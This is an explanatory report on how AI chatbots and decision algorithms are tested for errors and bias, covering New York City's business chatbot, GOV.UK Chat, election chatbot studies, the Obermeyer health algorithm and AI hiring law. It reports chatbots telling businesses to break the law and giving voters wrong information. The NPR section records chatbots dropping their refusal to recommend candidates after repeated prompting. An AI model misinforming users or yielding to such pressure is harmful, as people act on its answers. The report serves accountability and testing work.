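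A bank can test its own loan officers by adding wrong recommendations to some old loan files and counting how many the officers catch for each group of applicants. By the sample-size formula for separate groups, it would need about 90 planted errors per group to reliably tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 30%. It should also include correct recommendations and count how many the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error.

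Even a careful officer who reads one file at a time can't see that the model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clear rules on when to override the AI. The professionals in its experiment had asked for such rules, but the experiment didn't test either remedy.

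## Tests of chatbots in public use

No caseworker or loan officer checks a government chatbot's answer before the taxpayer who asked acts on it. That answer depends on much more than a language model. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, first classifies each request and searches official guidance for relevant passages. It then gives these to one of Anthropic's Claude models, with instructions to answer only from them. One filter blocks inappropriate questions and another checks the reply, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot.

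Any part of a chatbot service can fail. If the search misses the page on late-payment penalties, even an excellent model will leave them out. If a filter is too strict, the user gets no answer. A test of the live service covers all the parts together, including the operator's latest changes. But outsiders can only type questions and read the replies, so they usually can't tell which part caused a mistake.

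### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023 to give business owners information from more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions a small business owner might ask about housing, labour and consumer law.

The Markup published the results on 29 March 2024. The chatbot had said that employers could take workers' tips, landlords could refuse housing vouchers, and businesses could refuse cash. A 2020 city law forbids businesses to refuse cash. The Markup also reported that the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage. A shop that stopped taking cash on the chatbot's advice would break the law and turn away customers without bank accounts.

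A tenants' lawyer had asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and it had told him no. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that when its reporters asked twice in exactly the same words, both replies were very different from the one he got. An outsider can't easily tell whether the city had changed the chatbot in the meantime or its answers varied at random.

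Within days, the city added a more prominent warning that users should double-check the answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. The reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes.

Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", but kept it online and promised to fix it. The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". The office also pointed to the disclaimers, but these are a weak defence because the chatbot was meant to save business owners from searching the city's website, and an owner who checks every answer there saves little time.

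The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the first story.

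### From a fault to an error rate

A few questions were enough to prove that New York's chatbot was faulty, because telling a landlord to break the law is a fault however well the chatbot answers everyone else. But the reporters' examples don't show how often it was wrong. They chose subjects on which a mistake would matter, and would have found similar examples whether the error rate was 3% or 40%. The city's figure of thousands of accurate answers doesn't give an error rate either, because the city didn't say how many answers were inaccurate.

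To estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, a tester needs a random sample of the questions people really ask, and usually only the operator has a record of them. If 30 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, the error rate is probably between 7% and 14%. If none of the 300 is wrong, the true rate could still be about 1%.

A random sample can miss a serious fault on a rare subject. If one question in 1,000 is about housing vouchers and the chatbot gets every one wrong, those errors add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. A sample of 300 questions would probably not include any about vouchers. A reporter who asks about vouchers would find the fault immediately.

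Targeted questions lose much of their value once a tester publishes them, because the operator can correct those answers and leave similar mistakes in place. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot has improved should keep some questions unpublished.

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service built its first prototype in July 2023 and judged later versions by six criteria:

- Groundedness: the answer follows the official pages that the search found.
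- Relevance and answer rate: the chatbot addresses the question, and handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- Factual accuracy: every fact matches official guidance.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details.
- Reliability: the service and its answers are consistent.
- Reputational safety: the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate answers that would embarrass the government.

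None of the six asks whether different groups of users get equally good answers.

In the Government Digital Service's tests of GOV.UK Chat, subject experts and automated tools, including LLM judges, graded the answers. In the first public pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The agency credits its data scientists and better underlying models, but it doesn't say whether both figures come from the same questions, so part of the rise could reflect an easier set.

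The agency quietly added the chatbot to its app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that week.

The remaining 10% may include answers that contain no false statements, because assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content. The agency says the inaccurate answers often address only part of the question, but it doesn't say how many of them would cost someone money. The 90% appears to leave out questions that got no answer. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if nine in ten of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

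*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test in May in which the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions. The chatbot correctly said that £5,000 of bank interest was below the level that requires registering for a tax return, and added that other factors might still require one. But it wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe tax.

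An omission can do as much damage as a false statement. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, and the chatbot answered no. That is correct only if their total taxable income is £35,000 or less, so someone with the same pension and £5,000 in rental income could face an unexpected charge. The chatbot also suggested checking total income, but a reader could easily stop at "no".

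The Times asked the chatbot what would happen to a parent's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. According to Public Sector Network, the chatbot replied that the parent would remain eligible but didn't mention that eligibility ends above £100,000. The parent would be exactly at the limit, so any other income could end the family's entitlement.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked the app's chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer, even after rewording the question as the chatbot suggested. Which? warns that users remain responsible for their tax and probably couldn't get a penalty overturned by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the guidance.

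LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, though from a small sample. The difference would matter if larger tests confirmed it, because tax is among the subjects people ask about most, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The agency's reports on the pilots give one accuracy figure for all topics and no results by user group. It could break down the results by topic, since it reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot alone. Breaking them down by group would be harder, because the service stores conversations separately from users' identities. The agency could instead ask the chatbot the same question in fluent and less fluent English and compare the answers.

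### Voting information in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the firm Dewey Digital tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It asked them about 63 close races in the American midterm elections, using wording from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers, as Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

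In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product answered the same number of these questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk of using any particular product. The announcement doesn't give the number of voting answers in the sample, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge.

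In November, McQue covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active.

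Large tests often use a developer interface, or API, because it lets a program send questions to a model and collect the answers. The API can lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the public product. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company added registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, to ChatGPT. A test of the underlying model alone could miss that improvement.

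Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the public version of Claude was more accurate. The nonprofit told NPR that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. Outsiders need the paired answers to verify this internal comparison. Anthropic could also put the same questions to its public product and publish the results.

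NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters with different political views. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, so a test that stopped after one question would have recorded only refusals. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of the chatbots gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters.

### Answers in Spanish

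*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June with 2,400 prompts in English and Spanish. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chose ten states where recent rule changes or past controversies made mistakes more likely. For ordinary voting questions, they wrote reference answers from official sources and had analysts grade each response.

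| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, all six models | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate, all six models | 12% | 18% |
| Accurate and complete, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Accurate and complete, Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The researchers ran each prompt only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They tested five of the models through an API but had to type the questions into Meta's public chatbot by hand, so Muse Spark's results are hard to compare with the others. The language gap is more convincing because accuracy fell for every model.

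In the autumn test, 32% of Spanish voting questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A tester who measured accuracy only among the answers given would miss this difference. GOV.UK Chat doesn't offer translations because the government can't yet guarantee their accuracy, which leaves people who don't read English without its help.

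### Monitoring a service that keeps changing

Each of these tests describes a service at a single point in time. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that companies can change a chatbot without announcing it, and that researchers can't go back and check what it would have answered last month. They recommend asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers.

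The AI Watchman system asks chatbots about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything in response to the debate, but a single test a month earlier or later would have missed the rise.

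Monitoring chatbots by repeatedly asking them test questions can be expensive. During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Chatbot operators can monitor their own systems more directly because they see the real conversations. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses automated checks to flag possible problems for people to review.

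| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted outside questions | A specific harmful answer | How often people get such answers | The testers |
| Large outside test | Differences between products or languages | Safeguards absent from the API, and what users really ask | The testers or their funder |
| Operator's own evaluation | Error rates on real questions, and which part failed | Harms that its criteria leave out | The operator |
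| Operator's live monitoring | New problems in real conversations | Plausible errors that nobody flags | The operator |
| Repeated outside questions | Changes over time, including unannounced ones | The reason for a change | The researchers |

A chatbot's operator has the best evidence of how well it works and the most reason to publish that evidence selectively. After GOV.UK Chat's quiet release, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot, but its launch announcement gave no new accuracy figure. GDS could check a random sample of answers each month and publish the number checked, the error rate for each topic and a separate count of errors that could cause someone to lose money or a benefit.

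Outside testers are free to publish their findings but depend on companies for access. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research led Microsoft to improve Copilot's safeguards for election questions in German, but that restricted data access hindered its tests of other chatbots.

Even an operator that reads every complaint can miss harm to people who never use its chatbot. New York's chatbot had a feedback option, but a tenant whose landlord consulted it and then refused her housing voucher would have had no reason to know a chatbot was involved.

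## Records of real decisions and audits required by law

A name-swap experiment can show that a hiring model responds to names, but only the employer's records show who got interviews. Records can also include what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid or how ill a patient became. Researchers need these outcomes to check whether a model is wrong more often about one group, which can happen even if it gives identical files identical answers.

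### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of this kind, examined software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The software was a conventional prediction algorithm, not an LLM. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

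The researchers obtained the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The algorithm didn't use race, so changing only a patient's recorded race in a test would not have changed the score.

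The researchers instead compared patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The cause was the developer's use of the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients even when it predicted costs accurately.

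Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs due to its top 3% of patients | Black patients as a share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The study's more famous result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation never gave a place to sick white patients below the cut-off, and it used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict. The 26.7% in the table is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

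Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. It would have been 29.2% if the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

The study covers one hospital, and a count of chronic conditions is only a rough measure of who would benefit from extra care. But the same mistake is easy to make with an LLM. If a bank grades its model on how often it agrees with past loan officers, a model that copies the officers' biases will get a high score.

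### What the records leave out

Real applicants differ in ways the records don't show. Suppose a bank refuses Black applicants 5 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same income, debts and credit score, but its data don't include savings. If the bank refuses applicants without savings 20 points more often than those with savings, savings could explain the whole gap only if the share without savings were 25 points higher among the Black applicants (0.25 × 20 = 5). A researcher without savings data can still ask whether a difference that large is plausible. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend checks of this kind.

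Adding more controls can also hide discrimination. Kusner and Loftus give the example of previous offences, which partly reflect where the police have looked for crime. A study that compares only people with the same record will miss the harm that comes from uneven policing.

Many records don't include the applicant's group. Mortgage lenders have to report race under HMDA, but federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about it for a car loan or credit card, so analysts often guess race from surnames and addresses. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. If 20% of the people an analyst labels Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the approval rates will appear to be 64% and 79%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. This assumes that mislabelled people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their own group. If they aren't,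 the measured gap could be too small or too large.

The third weakness is that nobody knows whether the people a bank refused would have repaid. Even the outcomes of approved borrowers can mislead. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In Group A, 90 of the 100 approved borrowers have a 95% chance and 10 have an 80% chance. In Group B, 50 have a 95% chance and 50 have an 80% chance. About 93.5% of the approved borrowers in Group A will repay, compared with 87.5% in Group B. The bank seems to have set a lower standard for Group B, although it used the same 80% cutoff for both. A bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some losses.

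### New York City's hiring audits

Outsiders rarely get the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had, but New York City's Local Law 144 gives them a summary of some employers' records. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

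The auditor has to calculate adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the city's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of its selection rate.

That substitution can hide a large gap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The ratio is 48% ÷ 52%, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the interview ratio is 6% ÷ 14%, or 0.43. The employer could comply with the law by publishing the first figure.

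The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The audit leaves out age and disability. It doesn't test whether the scores predict job performance or count how many qualified people the tool rejects.

Many employers may be able to avoid the audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer whose managers play that role is exempt. But Wilson and colleagues found that people often follow a biased tool, so the tool may still have a large influence when a manager makes the final choice.

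For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in New York had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. An employer without an audit may not use a tool the law covers, and outsiders can't tell whether it does, so these figures don't show how many employers broke the law.

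In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible agency.

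The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new data-analysis division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, writes that the city has begun to issue fines under the law, which allows up to $1,500 per violation per day, but doesn't name any company that has paid one.

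The city has had similar trouble keeping track of its own AI. In August 2026, state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### Lawsuits and settlements

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that researchers would never see. But people often mistake an early ruling for a finding of discrimination.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates against them. In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of the claims. Mills lists the alleged grounds as race, age and disability, while Gao and colleagues refer to Black applicants, women and older workers. Mills also reports that California law could apply to jobs in other states if the alleged discrimination originated in Workday's California operations.

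When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The June ruling therefore means a software vendor, not only the employer, may have to answer discrimination claims, but it doesn't establish that Workday's software discriminates, which the company denies.

Plaintiffs who sued Eightfold in January 2026 argue instead that the company's candidate scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. Mills explains that they object because applicants are not notified and cannot challenge a score. If they win, applicants could gain access to some of the records needed to detect errors, even if no one proves discrimination.

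In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up fair-lending tests and strengthen oversight of its models. No court ruled on the allegations, and paying a settlement is not an admission that they were true.

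The alleged mechanism is plausible, because the language models that Cook and Kazinnik tested usually charged Howard University graduates more than Brigham Young graduates with the same finances. A college's default rate may help predict repayment, but using it also penalizes an applicant for the circumstances of other students.

### American law on unequal outcomes

The disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. A case now has three steps:

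1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department attacked the doctrine itself. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) interprets all three steps of the legal test in favour of employers. Workers would have to show from the start that the practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. An employer could justify any practice that is "rational, convenient,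 or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers would also need specific evidence that an alternative works equally well.

The opinion is not a court ruling. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't eliminate private or state-law claims. The Supreme Court may change the law anyway. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about race in middle-school admissions (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026), which Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says could also affect employment law.

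These laws mostly create a risk of being sued and don't require a particular test. The position for each type of decision is:

| Decision | Can someone challenge a neutral rule because of its effects? | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, under Title VII and many state laws, but federal agencies have retreated | The EEOC's 1978 guidelines tell employers to check for adverse impact, but the agency has proposed withdrawing them. New York City requires audits of some tools |
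| Mortgages | Yes, in court under the Fair Housing Act | Lenders still have a reason to measure gaps between groups |
| Car loans and credit cards | Not under the federal credit rules in force since July 2026, unless courts overturn them, but some state laws allow it | The reason to test depends more on the state |
| Federally funded hospitals and benefit programmes | The Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025 | Other federal agencies and states have their own rules |

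Since October 2025, California's hiring regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim.

### Whether to judge a system by unequal outcomes

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit over any gap may start to hire by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination. This risk is real for AI developers, since several of the hiring models in earlier sections favoured Black or female candidates,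 perhaps because of training meant to reduce bias.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterises how the doctrine works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the doctrine prevents employers from excluding groups without justification. An employer whose practice produces a large gap between groups doesn't automatically lose, because it can defend the practice at the second step.

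The health algorithm is a good reason to keep looking at outcomes. Predicting cost kept sick patients out of a programme meant for them, and a modest change would have let many of them in. But the algorithm didn't use race, and there is no sign that anyone intended to harm Black patients. Predicting cost was rational, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Under the Justice Department's reading, an employer could probably defend a comparable hiring tool easily.

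But the evidence in that case was much stronger than a raw gap. Black patients made up 19% of those enrolled in the programme and 12% of the sample, so a simple adverse impact ratio would have been in their favour. The researchers found the problem by comparing selection with medical need. Unequal selection rates are a reason to investigate, but a system can also discriminate when the rates are equal.

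### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate-impact case suggests testing many models and choosing one with a smaller gap between groups. Developers can usually build many that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual applicants, for example by changing the inputs or training settings.

Suppose a bank uses Model 1 and tests two alternatives on 5,000 old applications:

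| | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 91.0% | 70% | 52% | 18 pp |
| Model 2 | 90.8% | 69% | 61% | 8 pp |
| Model 3 | 86.0% | 66% | 64% | 2 pp |

Model 2 cuts the gap by more than half and makes only two more mistakes per 1,000 applications than Model 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. Model 3 has the smallest gap but makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 than Model 1, so the bank could reasonably say that it isn't equally effective.

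The bank should check Model 2 on new applications before switching. If it tried 100 models and kept the one with the smallest gap, the small gap would be partly luck. Zollo and colleagues warn of "d-hacking", in which developers, perhaps unintentionally, find a test that makes a system look fair, but the result doesn't hold in actual use. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because the bank knows only whether the people it approved repaid.

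With an LLM, the alternatives include a different prompt or fewer inputs. For example, a bank could delete the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which Agarwal and colleagues included in their prompts, and test whether its model became worse at predicting repayment.

The choice of what to predict matters as well as the choice of model. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group by predicting illness instead of cost. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, so whether it was as effective as the cost model depends on whether the programme was meant to save money or to care for the sickest people. An organisation has to decide what its programme is for before it compares models.

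Some lawyers might argue that choosing a model because of its racial gap is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel says even a race-neutral action is discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. But in the New Haven ruling, the court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Comparing models before using one is closer to designing an exam than to throwing out its results, and the chosen model can apply the same rule to everyone. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning protects a developer.

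### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anyone has shown that a system causes harm. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, determine eligibility for public benefits or triage emergency patients.

Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, document and test the systems, and design them so people can oversee them. They must also assess whether each system conforms to the Act before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign trained staff to oversee them, monitor their performance and keep their logs for at least six months. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first using a system.

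The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so two companies could test the same system differently and both claim to comply. It addresses missing group data by letting developers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

Most of these duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have until 2 August 2028. Until then, a job applicant in Europe who suspects that software rejected her unfairly has to rely on existing discrimination law and the GDPR.
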